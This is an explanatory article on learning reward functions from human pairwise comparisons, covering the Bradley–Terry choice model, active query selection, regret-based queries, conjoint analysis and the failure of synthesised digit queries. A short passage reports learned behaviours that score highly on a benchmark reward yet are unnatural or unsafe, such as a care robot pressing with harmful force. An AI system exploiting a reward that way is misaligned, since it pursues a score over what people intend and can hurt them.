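# Why questions used to learn human values must describe situations people can judge

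## Learning what people value by asking them to compare

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their choices. In each question, called a query, the person compares two options, such as two robot motions or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Software uses these choices to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. Further training then pushes the robot or chatbot towards high scores. Developers of language models call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has become one of their main tools for fitting models to human preferences.

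### Why designers ask for comparisons

For some tasks, nobody knows how to begin writing a reward function by hand, which is the obvious alternative to asking people for comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward function for scrambling an egg would have to take in the robot's sensor readings and return a number for how well the scrambling is going.

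Reward functions for simple tasks can go wrong too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward function for a simulated creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the goal was to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. About 53% of the experts wrote a function that gave the highest total score to some other behaviour. For instance, if a function rewards the creature as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the optimal behaviour is to stand at the water and drink forever. The experts tended to score each moment by itself, but the training algorithm adds up the scores over the whole run.

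Laypeople may be better at this than the result suggests. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 non-experts to specify three small robot tasks, once as a list of facts to bring about and once as numerical scores. Participants got 53% of the scores and 82% of the lists wrong, but the two methods did about equally well once the demonstration videos marked which facts had stopped being true. Scores took more effort and more time (an average of 149 seconds, against 82 for lists). However, each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, so participants could go through all of them, and no such list exists for a kitchen.

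Language models now write much of the code for reward functions, and their reward functions typically beat human ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). But a high score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, so somebody still has to look at the behaviour and judge it. In the paper's tests with a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 learned behaviours exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. A scripted figure that hops along facing backwards scores about as well. A simulated care robot that had learned to scratch a patient's itch did well on its benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

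People can express that judgement in several ways. In *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) explain that demonstrating a motion is hard on a robot with many joints, pushing a moving robot into a better path can be dangerous, and rating one motion at a time takes more mental effort than comparing two. Similarly, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choosing between two written answers is often much easier than writing the ideal one. However, Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in only some domains.

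### From a choice to a set of weights

Suppose a household robot carries a cup across a living room, and its owner cares about two things: how fast it goes and how much room it leaves to the nearest obstacle. Measurable properties like these are features, and φ(option) stands for the list of feature values of one option. The weights, w, are numbers saying how much each feature matters to this owner. The standard model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

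R(option) = w · φ(option)

Suppose the owner's weights are 2 for speed (in metres per second) and 4 for distance from the sofa (in metres). Route A, at 0.5 metres per second and 0.6 metres from the sofa, scores 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Route B, at 0.8 metres per second and 0.2 metres from the sofa, scores 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.4.

Real people waver, so the model turns the gap between scores into a probability. The Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of choosing A over B the logistic function of the score difference:

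P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. The owner's difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The rule implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference is huge. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of any answer at 95%.

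The rule uses only the difference between the scores, and in the linear model that difference depends only on the feature difference, the features of A minus those of B. Here it is −0.3 for speed and +0.4 for distance. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, note that these numbers summarize all the information the model gets from a query. If two routes down a hallway had the same feature difference as the two routes through the living room, the algorithm would treat both pairs as the same query, but the owner would be judging a different scene, perhaps a much more confusing one.

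The same equation applies to language models. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take features from inside the network (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA) and learn one weight for each. People can't point to one of these numbers in a paragraph of text the way they can point to a gap beside a sofa. In robotics, designers usually pick the features themselves, and Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that a poor choice yields a model that misses what the user prefers. The weighted sum is also a convenience. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls it very limiting and replaces it with a more flexible curve. The mathematics of choosing queries is still clearest for the linear version.

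The system doesn't know the owner's weights. It starts with a range of possible weights and a probability for each, then updates those probabilities as the owner answers questions. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose there are only two candidates, a careful owner with weights 2 and 4, who picks route A 73% of the time, and an impatient one with weights 6 and 2, who picks it 27% of the time. Each starts with a probability of one half. When the real owner picks A, the system multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that this candidate would pick A, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The careful candidate rises to 73% and the impatient one falls to 27%. A second answer of the same kind would raise the careful candidate to 88%. If both candidates had been equally likely to pick A, the answer would not have changed their probabilities. Working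 systems do this over a continuous range of weights, usually by keeping a large random sample of them.

### Choosing what to ask

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and a person needs a few seconds to make it. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer the average query. At that rate, the 700 queries for a simulated robot task took less than an hour. The total was that low only because the learned reward function stood in for the human on more than 99% of the system's interactions. Other kinds of questions take much more effort to answer. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) mention medical assistance, where a single label may require expert knowledge and careful thought.

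Active learning means choosing each query for what its answer is expected to teach. A common measure is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights once the person has answered. Active learning can greatly reduce the data needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose which language-model answers to send for annotation and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. But when Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most, the results got worse in some tasks.

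The candidates can come from a pool or be built from scratch. A pool is a fixed collection of options, such as recorded motions or texts that a model has already written, and the algorithm picks the best pair in it. A pool of real recordings contains only things that actually happened, but it may not include a pair with the feature difference that the algorithm calculates to be best. Building the options from scratch is called query synthesis. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this for a simulated self-driving car in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their program searched the continuous space of possible manoeuvres, subject to the car's dynamics, for the pair whose answer would rule out the most weights. It learned faster than versions that did not synthesise queries or did not choose them actively. However, Biyik and colleagues call such searches extremely slow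 and report that participants in a later study complained about the speed.

The procedure in Shi and Knox's *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) first calculates the cut that best divides the remaining possible weights, then constructs two trajectories (complete courses of behaviour) whose feature difference produces that cut. Shi and Knox compare the result to a game of "would you rather". The number of queries needed grows little faster than the number of features, but this guarantee depends on being free to construct any pair the calculation calls for. Shi and Knox concede that non-experts may struggle with unfamiliar hypotheticals, and suggest rounding the numbers or shifting the trajectories towards more familiar ones before showing them. Either change can move the feature difference away from the calculated one. How much that would matter with real people is unknown,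 since the work is theoretical and includes no user study.

### From calculation to answer

Between the best query on paper and a useful answer lie six steps.

1. Calculate the query. The algorithm finds the feature difference that should teach the most: for the cup-carrying robot, perhaps 0.3 metres per second of speed against 0.4 metres of distance.
2. Find a feasible instance, meaning one able to exist. The robot must be capable of both motions in some actual room. In the case of language, two texts must really have the requested features.
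3. Make it recognisable. The person has to understand what the situation is, and options built from numbers can fail here even when they are perfectly well defined, as when synthesised handwritten digits came out as shapes that people could not name.
4. Make the options distinguishable. An owner can see 40 centimetres of extra room beside a sofa and will probably miss two.
5. Render it, that is, turn each option into the video, simulation or paragraph that the person sees. Some features do not survive this. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 for jobs like pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for simulated care tasks, where success depends on contact forces that a video hardly shows.
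6. Get an answer, from someone who is attending to the difference in question.

The standard calculation accounts for the first step and sometimes the second, but assumes the others hold. It assumes that the person perceives the full difference in score between the options and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry rule. The thesis to test is that a query is as useful as calculated only if every step holds.

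The theoretical model in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the score difference between two options by an attention factor before applying the choice rule. If a bad camera angle reduces that factor to a tenth, an owner who would pick cup route A 73% of the time after a proper look picks it only 52% of the time. The system then rates the two routes as nearly equal, and the answers would split the same way if they really were nearly equal. In Xing's analysis, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so with a tenth of the attention the system needs about a hundred times as many answers.

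If attention dropped by the same factor on every query, all the scores would shrink together and keep their order, and the only harm would be needing more answers. Uneven attention can change the order. Xing constructs a case with three options whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. People choose the first over the second 60% of the time, the first over the third 60% of the time, and the second over the third, where the contrast is easy to see, 88% of the time. The majority is correct in every comparison, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the second option highest. More answers of the same kind only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong order.

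## The best question on paper and the questions that can be asked

### Every answer cuts the space of weights

The calculation of the best query is easiest to follow with an owner who always picks the route with the higher score. Her answer then depends only on whether w · ψ is positive or negative, where ψ (psi) is the feature difference. In the earlier comparison of two cup routes, ψ was −0.3 for speed and +0.4 for distance from the sofa, so she picks the slower, wider route if 0.4 times her weight on distance is more than 0.3 times her weight on speed. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the weights that make these two products equal form a straight line through the origin, and her answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions.

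Only the direction of ψ matters for an error-free answer, so two routes that differed by −0.03 and +0.04 would give the same line. The overall size of the weights doesn't matter either, since doubling them both changes no choice. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) works out what a learner could achieve if it could ask about any direction. With two features, the possible directions of the weights form a circle, and the best query draws a line through the centre with half of the remaining probability on each side. This is binary search, the method of guessing a number by asking whether it lies above the midpoint. Eight answers are enough to find the direction to within one degree. For d features, the algorithm solves d − 1 of these two-feature problems and combines the results, so the number of answers grows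 roughly in proportion to the number of features.

The search still works when some answers are wrong, but it takes longer. If one answer in ten is reversed at random, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every weight consistent with the answer by 1.8 and that of every other weight by 0.2, then looks for the next question that splits the probability evenly. This takes fewer queries than asking each question several times and using the majority answer.

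When an even split isn't available, the software needs a way to rank the queries it does have. Sadigh and colleagues ranked them by volume removal. "Volume" here means the total probability over all candidate weights before rescaling. Each answer multiplies a candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer, so the total shrinks. In the criterion that Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write down, the best query is the one that maximises

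min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where P(A | w) is the chance that a person with weights w picks option A, and E is the average over the current posterior. The two terms are the volumes that the two possible answers would remove. Taking the smaller one protects against the less helpful answer.

Information gain, the other common measure, is the expected drop in entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

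H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

It also equals the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would be left if the system already knew the weights. In the earlier example, the careful owner and the impatient one are equally likely, and they pick the wider route 73% and 27% of the time, respectively. The system therefore gives each answer a 50% chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. But neither owner always picks the same route, so 0.84 bits would remain even if the system knew which owner was answering. The query therefore yields only 0.16 bits. Volume removal doesn't subtract the remaining uncertainty, so it rates a query with two identical routes just as highly, because either answer removes half the volume. Biyik and colleagues chose information gain over volume removal because it gave consistently better results.

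When answers are error-free, the same query is best under both measures: the one that divides the candidates most evenly. Each chance is then either 0 or 1, and the volume removed is the share of candidates on the wrong side of the cut.

### From a set of weights to a product

Market researchers met the same problem years before roboticists did. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a widely used survey technique, respondents see a few product profiles, such as cameras with different prices and features, and pick the one they prefer. The researchers use these choices to estimate how much each attribute is worth to each respondent. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) used each respondent's earlier answers to design that respondent's next question.

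After several answers, the weights that fit all of them fill a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides. Many planes would cut it in half. But if the solid is long and thin, a cut along its length leaves two pieces that are even thinner and just as long, so the answer would only refine what the researchers already know well. Toubia, Hauser and Simester therefore cut across the longest axis. Finding the longest line inside a polyhedron of many dimensions would keep the respondent waiting, so their software approximates the solid with an ellipsoid and uses the ellipsoid's longest axis.

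The axis meets the surface of the polyhedron at two points. Each point is a set of weights, which amounts to an imaginary customer, and a respondent can't choose between imaginary customers. The software has to turn both into products. It gives each imaginary customer the same budget M and works out which product that customer would assemble:

maximise z · u, subject to z · c ≤ M

Here z lists the product's attributes, u is the customer's weights, and c is the list of prices. The prices are set to the current central estimate of the real respondent's weights, so two products that use up the same budget are worth about the same to a person with exactly those weights. The resulting cut passes close to the centre of the polyhedron.

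The cut would pass exactly through the centre if attributes could take any value. But a camera has either a fixed or a changeable cover, so the cut misses slightly. It may also be tilted, since the difference between the two products doesn't always line up with the axis. Sometimes the imaginary customers assemble the same product. The software then tries another budget (up to 30 times in the simulations). If it never finds two different products, it stops asking questions, which happened rarely.

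A large catalogue makes it possible to choose questions close to the ideal. In a survey for a business school, 354 respondents each answered 12 questions by choosing among four executive programmes. The programmes had eight attributes, which allowed 11,664 possible combinations. If every question divides the remaining weights evenly, an estimate based on the early answers should predict the later ones no better than chance, which is one in four. The actual success rates matched this prediction almost perfectly. However, the school needed a single method of choosing questions, so the survey could not show whether the weights were more accurate than ordinary questions would have produced.

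In the simulations, the benefit depended on how reliably people answered. When simulated respondents were consistent and had varied tastes, the typical error in the weights was 57% of their average size, against 82% for a standard fixed questionnaire. Random questions did nearly as well, at 60%. When respondents were erratic and had similar tastes, the fixed questionnaire did better, with an error of 96% against 103%.

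Erratic answers cause errors because the method treats every answer as certain. After a single wrong choice, it discards the side of the polyhedron that holds the respondent's true weights, and no later question can bring that side back. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, keep some probability on the discarded side. They tested the revised method in a survey of 2,255 keen wine drinkers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, who also ranked six cases of wine for a prize draw. Of these, 1,728 answered one set of questions that the revised method adapted to them and another set tuned to the average drinker. In Australia and New Zealand, predictions from the adapted questions correlated with the real rankings at 0.48, against 0.45 for the others. In the United States, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29. The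 benefit with real people was therefore small, even though the software could choose from 1,024 possible wines.

### Differences that no pair of options has

A feature difference can become a query only if two possible options differ in exactly that way. The feasible set contains all such differences. With a large catalogue, the set is usually dense enough to include one close to the ideal. A robot has no catalogue, and its movements must obey its dynamics, the equations that determine how its position and speed change when its motors act. These often force features to change together. For example, a robot that tosses a ball with limited force can't maximize both height and distance in the same throw. In a crowded living room, the only fast route may brush past the sofa.

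Biyik and colleagues wanted to ask a batch of varied queries at once, so they sorted promising queries into clusters by feature difference and took the most central real query from each. They didn't use the cluster's average because, as they point out, there may be no two trajectories whose feature difference equals the average.

Assuming error-free answers makes the problem look smaller than it is. Under that assumption, only the direction of ψ matters, so a robot that can vary its speed and clearance independently, even by only 1 cm/s and 1 cm, can produce every direction by comparing two nearly identical routes. These queries are perfect in theory, but a real owner could not tell the routes apart. In practice, the feasible set contains only differences large enough to notice, so it is much sparser.

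One remedy is to search over motions the robot can perform, as Sadigh and colleagues did for their simulated car. The optimiser chooses a starting situation and two sequences of control inputs, such as steering and acceleration. A simulator computes the motion each sequence produces, and the features are calculated from that motion. But the search is large. A seven-joint robot arm moving for 20 time steps needs 140 numbers for each motion and 280 for a pair, plus the starting position. Biyik and colleagues shortened their test tasks to keep the search manageable.

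A bank of ready-made motions avoids most of this work. Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, calculated each pair's feature difference once, and reused the results for every query. Searching over control inputs took an average of 79 seconds per query for a simulated car and 189 seconds for a swimming robot. Choosing queries from the bank in batches of ten cut this to four to six seconds. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that these figures somewhat overstate the bank's advantage because they exclude the time spent preparing it. A bank can also miss the best pair, and the search time grows in proportion to the bank's size.

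In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, though, the full search didn't always learn faster. They built one artificial system in which the control inputs are the features, so the optimiser can choose any combination within range. The full search beat every batch method on that system. It did poorly with a simulated lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot, and they suspect the optimiser settled on queries that were better than similar ones but far from the best. Newer methods still use pools. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to speed up learning by tracking only a few combinations of a neural network's many parameters, and its algorithm takes each query from a fixed pool.

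The number of questions a learner needs to ask about a fixed collection of items depends on what the items are. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner that has to sort n items into those a person likes and those the person dislikes. The learner may ask whether the person likes an item or which of two items the person likes more. If it could ask anything, it could halve the remaining possibilities with each question, but Kane and colleagues call unrestricted questions useless in practice because a person has to answer them. When each item has two features, the restricted questions are nearly as good, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. With three features, the number needed for some collections grows in proportion to n, so doubling the collection roughly doubles the number of questions.

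A query can be feasible and still be hard to answer. Ten people answered 150 queries from Bıyık and Sadigh's bank about driving and tossing a ball towards two baskets. Every throw was physically possible, but some participants weren't sure what to prefer when the ball landed between the baskets, and the weights learned from their answers remained much less certain than other people's.

### Four routes through a living room

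A small example shows how restricting the options affects the calculation. Suppose the cup-carrying robot has only four routes, each scored from 0 to 1 for speed and for clearance (the distance from the sofa). Route A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for clearance, route B 0.8 and 0.6, route C 0.5 and 0.7, and route D 0.1 and 0.8.

Only the relative size of the weights matters, so a single angle θ can describe an owner, with a weight of cos θ on speed and sin θ on clearance. An owner at 0° cares only about speed, and one at 90° only about clearance. All angles in between are equally likely at the start, and owners make no mistakes. The ideal first query splits this range at 45°. It would offer extra speed for an equal loss of clearance, but no two of the four routes differ in that way.

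For routes A and C, the owner is indifferent when 0.9 cos θ + 0.2 sin θ equals 0.5 cos θ + 0.7 sin θ. This simplifies to tan θ = 0.8, or θ = 38.7°. Owners below that angle pick A, and owners above it pick C. The same calculation for all six pairs gives these cuts:

| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in clearance | Cut | Information from a first query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | −0.4 | 14.0° | 0.625 bits |
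| A and C | 0.4 | −0.5 | 38.7° | 0.986 bits |
| A and D | 0.8 | −0.6 | 53.1° | 0.976 bits |
| B and C | 0.3 | −0.1 | 71.6° | 0.731 bits |
| B and D | 0.7 | −0.2 | 74.1° | 0.674 bits |
| C and D | 0.4 | −0.1 | 76.0° | 0.625 bits |

The best available question compares A with C. It divides the owners 43% to 57% and yields 0.986 bits, so the restriction loses almost no information on the first question.

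The loss comes later, because the six cuts divide the owners into seven ranges and no question can divide them further. Every owner between 14.0° and 38.7° ranks the routes B, A, C, D and gives the same answer to every question. Yet an owner at 15° values speed almost four times as much as clearance, and one at 38° only about 1.3 times as much. Knowing an owner's range provides 2.5 bits on average, which is the most that questions about these routes can provide. If ψ could be chosen freely, three questions would yield 3 bits, and a fourth would yield another.

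If owners made mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry rule predicts, the system could in principle tell the two owners apart, because the one at 15° would be closer to indifferent between A and B and would pick A more often. But it would have to ask the same person the same question many times, and each answer would have to be independent of the earlier ones.

Does it matter that the system can't separate them? For the choice among these four routes it doesn't, because both owners are happiest with B. The best route changes at only three angles:

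| Owner's angle | Best route | Share of owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 14.0° | A | 15.6% |
| 14.0° to 71.6° | B | 63.9% |
| 71.6° to 76.0° | C | 4.9% |
| 76.0° to 90° | D | 15.6% |

The most informative query, A against C, splits the possible weights at 38.7°, which is not one of these boundaries. Before any question, the robot's best guess is B, which is right for 64% of owners. B remains the best guess whether the owner prefers A or C, so the robot gains 0.986 bits about her weights but is as likely as before to take the wrong route. Comparing A with B yields only 0.625 bits, but any owner who picks A in that comparison likes A best of all the routes. If the robot takes route A for those owners and B for the rest, it is right 80% of the time.

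An information-seeking learner finds the best route here within three answers, but it keeps asking questions after that. For example, an owner at 60° prefers C to A and then B to C. These answers place her between 38.7° and 71.6°, so B is her best route. The query with the highest information gain is now A against D. It splits her remaining range almost evenly and provides 0.99 bits, but neither answer could change what the robot does.

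### Choosing queries by what the robot would do

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, build their method on the mismatch between the weights in a robot's planner and the behaviour they produce. Owners judge a robot by how it moves and don't care about the weights. In a simulated driving task, Wilde and colleagues compared 3,000 random sets of weights with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range. The errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clumps because many different weights led to the same manoeuvre, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

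Their alternative is to ask about the most expensive possible mistake. Regret is the loss from following a path that is best for one set of weights when another set is the true one. For rewards, it is

1 − (score of the chosen path) / (score of the best path)

with both scores calculated from the true weights. For every two sets of weights that are still plausible, the software finds the best path for each and adds up the regret in both directions. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two sets of weights, so that unlikely owners count for less, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result.

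With the four routes, the rule starts by comparing A and D. For an owner who cares only about speed, D scores 0.1 and A scores 0.9, so choosing D brings a regret of 89%. For one who cares only about clearance, choosing A instead of D brings a regret of 75%. No other pair has nearly as much regret. This query cuts at 53.1°, and B is the best route immediately on either side, so the regret rule doesn't start on a deciding boundary either. But the query does rule out the worst mistake. If the owner picks A, only A and B can still be best, and a second query comparing them is enough to decide. If she picks D, two more queries are enough. In this small example the rule is no faster than information gain, but it does show when to stop, because every regret is zero once a single route is best for all the remaining weights.

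Wilde and colleagues compared the two approaches in three simulated tasks, with ten queries per run and 200 runs per task. The information-based method, taken from earlier work, selects queries by the entropy of the weights. The main measure was path error, which is how much worse the learned path scored than the user's ideal one.

- **Driving with four features.** The two methods did about equally well overall. The regret method learned faster between the second and eighth queries, and the information-based method was slightly ahead at the end, with more accurate weights throughout.
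- **Driving with additional features**, such as acceleration and sideways movement. The information-based method made little progress after the sixth query and finished with a median error of about 5%. By the eighth query, the mean and median error of the regret method were close to zero.
- **A mobile robot with 19 weights**, mostly for areas of a building that the user wanted it to seek out or avoid. The regret method found the ideal path in nearly all runs after five queries. After eight, the information-based method had a median error of zero but a mean error of about 15%, because some runs went badly wrong. Both methods estimated the weights equally poorly.

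The mobile robot is closest to the living room example. It had only 5 to 32 candidate paths for each pair of start and goal, and both methods chose from the same paths. With so few paths, most of the information about 19 weights is irrelevant to which path is best.

The regret queries also looked easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for the information-based queries. With more features the figures were 0.96 and 0.92, and for the mobile robot both were 0.99. Two paths with high regret have very different scores, and the simulated user errs less when the scores are far apart. These results only show that the queries are easy for someone who follows the choice rule. Wilde and colleagues tested no real people, and a large difference in score can come from a feature that is hard to see. Some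 of the simulated users also had odd preferences, because their weights were random and could describe a driver who wants the car not to follow the road.

The method also needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights. This was quick for the mobile robot, but for the car the optimiser sometimes returned a poor path, so Wilde and colleagues kept a table of sampled paths to catch such cases. Their software searched only a sample of weights, because finding the exact pair with the highest regret is a hard optimisation problem.

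*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a planner. The designer supplies a function f that scores how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters, such as the ranking of a set of trajectories. The software then picks the query expected to produce the most agreement between two sets of weights drawn at random from the updated posterior. This calculation needs only a sample from the current posterior. Information gain is a special case in which f depends on the probability of the weights themselves, not on what they lead to.

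In the living room example, f could be 1 if two owners have the same best route and 0 otherwise. At the start, two randomly chosen owners agree 46% of the time. The most informative query, which compares A with C, raises the expected agreement only to 51%. The best query by this standard compares B with C. It raises the expected agreement to 67% and cuts at 71.6°, one of the three boundaries that decide the route.

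Ellis and colleagues tried several versions of f in a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and a language task with real data. Their queries did up to 85% better than queries chosen for information gain at learning reward functions that carry over to new settings. The designer still has to decide what should count as agreement and supply a representative set of situations to measure it on.

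## Generated situations that people cannot recognise

A query can be feasible and nearly perfect in theory, yet mean nothing to the person who has to answer it. The best-known case is an experiment that Kevin Lang and Eric Baum published in 1992 as *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (an "oracle" is whoever or whatever answers the queries). They wanted a program to learn to tell two handwritten digits apart by building images from scratch and asking people about them, but many of the images didn't look like any digit.

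### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

The algorithm had already worked well in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, where Baum and Lang used it to copy artificial neural networks, with the original network answering the queries. On two of the harder networks, standard training could fit only 90% of the examples after 150 hours of computing, while the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half.

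The program uses binary search. A digital image is a list of pixel brightnesses, so a straight line connects any picture of a 5 to any picture of a 7. Along the line, the 5 fades out as the 7 fades in, and somewhere the correct label changes. The program first asks about the midpoint, and ten answers locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length. To find the whole boundary between 5s and 7s, the program needs as many of these points as the image has pixels, so most of its questions are about images very close to the boundary.

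Unlike a neural network, a person doesn't have a definite answer for every such image. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and say that people's answers were very inconsistent. They add that psychologists find people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

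Lang and Baum, quoted in Bary's *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (2015), thought that flashing up one image after another and having people type a label "seemed likely to be error prone", so people instead moved a mouse to scan through the blends and clicked on the image that seemed to lie at the edge of recognisability. The results were still poor. Three methods that learned from ordinary labelled digits all did better, as did a baseline that used no answers and drew the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line connecting them. Only a boundary with a random tilt did worse.

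Lang and Baum concluded that people were not competent to answer the question. Many researchers took the result to mean that synthesised queries don't work in practice, but Bary thinks this goes too far. Searching for the edge of a digit is an odd task, and better ones are easy to think of. The query method was also tested without the additional real examples that the competing methods were trained on.

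Preference learners start from a better position, because their first queries separate owners who want different things, and each owner may be quite sure of her answer. But as the possible weights narrow, any query that splits them evenly tends to place the dividing line close to the real owner's weights, so she has to choose between options she likes almost equally.

An image can also lie on a boundary and still look like a digit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, steered an image generator towards pictures that classifiers could not clearly assign to either of two chosen digits. The generator's training on real handwriting kept the pictures natural. They collected 116,715 answers about 19,943 images from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who failed attention checks. For close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers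 named one of the two intended digits. However, participants had to pick a number from 0 to 9, so they could not report seeing no digit.

The people in this experiment often disagreed, and the classifiers were bad at predicting when. One network's uncertainty about an image had a correlation of only 0.08 with the spread of human answers. Extra training on those answers raised the correlation to 0.74. A system that picks queries by its own uncertainty may therefore be bad at predicting which ones people will find hard, although it can learn this from their answers.

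### What synthesis can gain over a pool

Researchers keep returning to synthesis because, in theory, a learner restricted to a pool can need far more questions. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, consider items with two measurable properties, so that each item is a point on a plane. A straight line separates the items a person says "yes" to from those they say "no" to. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 items arranged in a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the person says yes to just one item, a learner restricted to the pool has to try them one by one, and may need almost 1,000 questions to find it. A learner that can also ask about points off the circle can locate the line by a kind of binary search.

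Reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε with a pool and to ln(1/ε) with synthesis. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels with a pool, but only about one and a half times as many with synthesis. Comparisons have the same structure, because an owner's weights divide all possible feature differences into those she would accept and those she would reject.

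The advantage of free queries depends on the kind of rule the system is trying to learn. If a person says yes only to values within some interval on a scale, free queries find a very short interval no faster than a pool does, because it could be anywhere. If the person says yes to everything above a threshold, a pool is already enough for binary search. Wang and Dughmi also assume that every answer is correct, an assumption that failed for Lang and Baum's blurs, and leave mistaken answers to future work.

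Synthesis can also help when data is too rare to collect a useful pool, or when nearly all the examples in a pool are too far from the boundary to be very informative.

### What the early remedies give up

Most researchers responded to the digit experiment by abandoning synthesis and accepting the limits of a pool of real items. A compromise is to calculate the ideal query and then show the nearest real items. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, point out that this works for a single item but can fail for a pair. Suppose the ideal query about the four living-room routes compares one that scores 0.8 for speed and 0.5 for clearance with one that scores 0.7 and 0.6. The nearest real route to both is B, so the robot would ask the owner to compare B with itself. Nadagouda and colleagues instead search for the best pair as a whole, and measure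 its distance from the ideal by how much information the substitution would lose.

Another remedy is to let people say "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues worked out what a learner is still guaranteed to achieve if some of its questions get this answer. The learner needs more time as the number of unanswered cases grows. In one version of their model, the final classifier may give those cases any label. If nobody can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it hardly matters which label it gets. Arbitrary scores from a reward function are riskier, because later training pushes the robot towards whatever scores highest, which could be behaviour that nobody was able to judge.

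*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) still uses generated examples, but only ones close to real examples. The paper's illustration is a program that learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record the program invents from scratch may be gibberish to a doctor, but she can probably make sense of a real record with a few entries changed, and her answer may reveal which entries matter. For a record with 1,000 yes-or-no entries, the methods analysed in the paper would change on the order of ten.

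Keeping queries close to real examples limits what a learner can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Awasthi and colleagues show that every extra entry the learner may change lets it learn things it otherwise couldn't, and most of the existing algorithms they know of rely on queries far from any real example. Some problems barely get easier when the learner may change more entries. A learner that can query any string can learn finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) gives reasons to think that learning them remains hard even when the learner may change about 930 of every 1,000 symbols in a real example.

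An example that stays close to a real one can still be nonsensical, too. Changing one entry in a patient's record can give a two-year-old a 40-year smoking history. Zarecki and Markovitch (2018), in *Textual Membership Queries*, object that this work edits lists of features, whereas people judge the things those lists describe. A sentence is easy to turn into features, but the features usually can't be turned back into a sentence. A common representation of text records only which words occur, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have the same features, and the list "man, dog, cat" is not a sentence.

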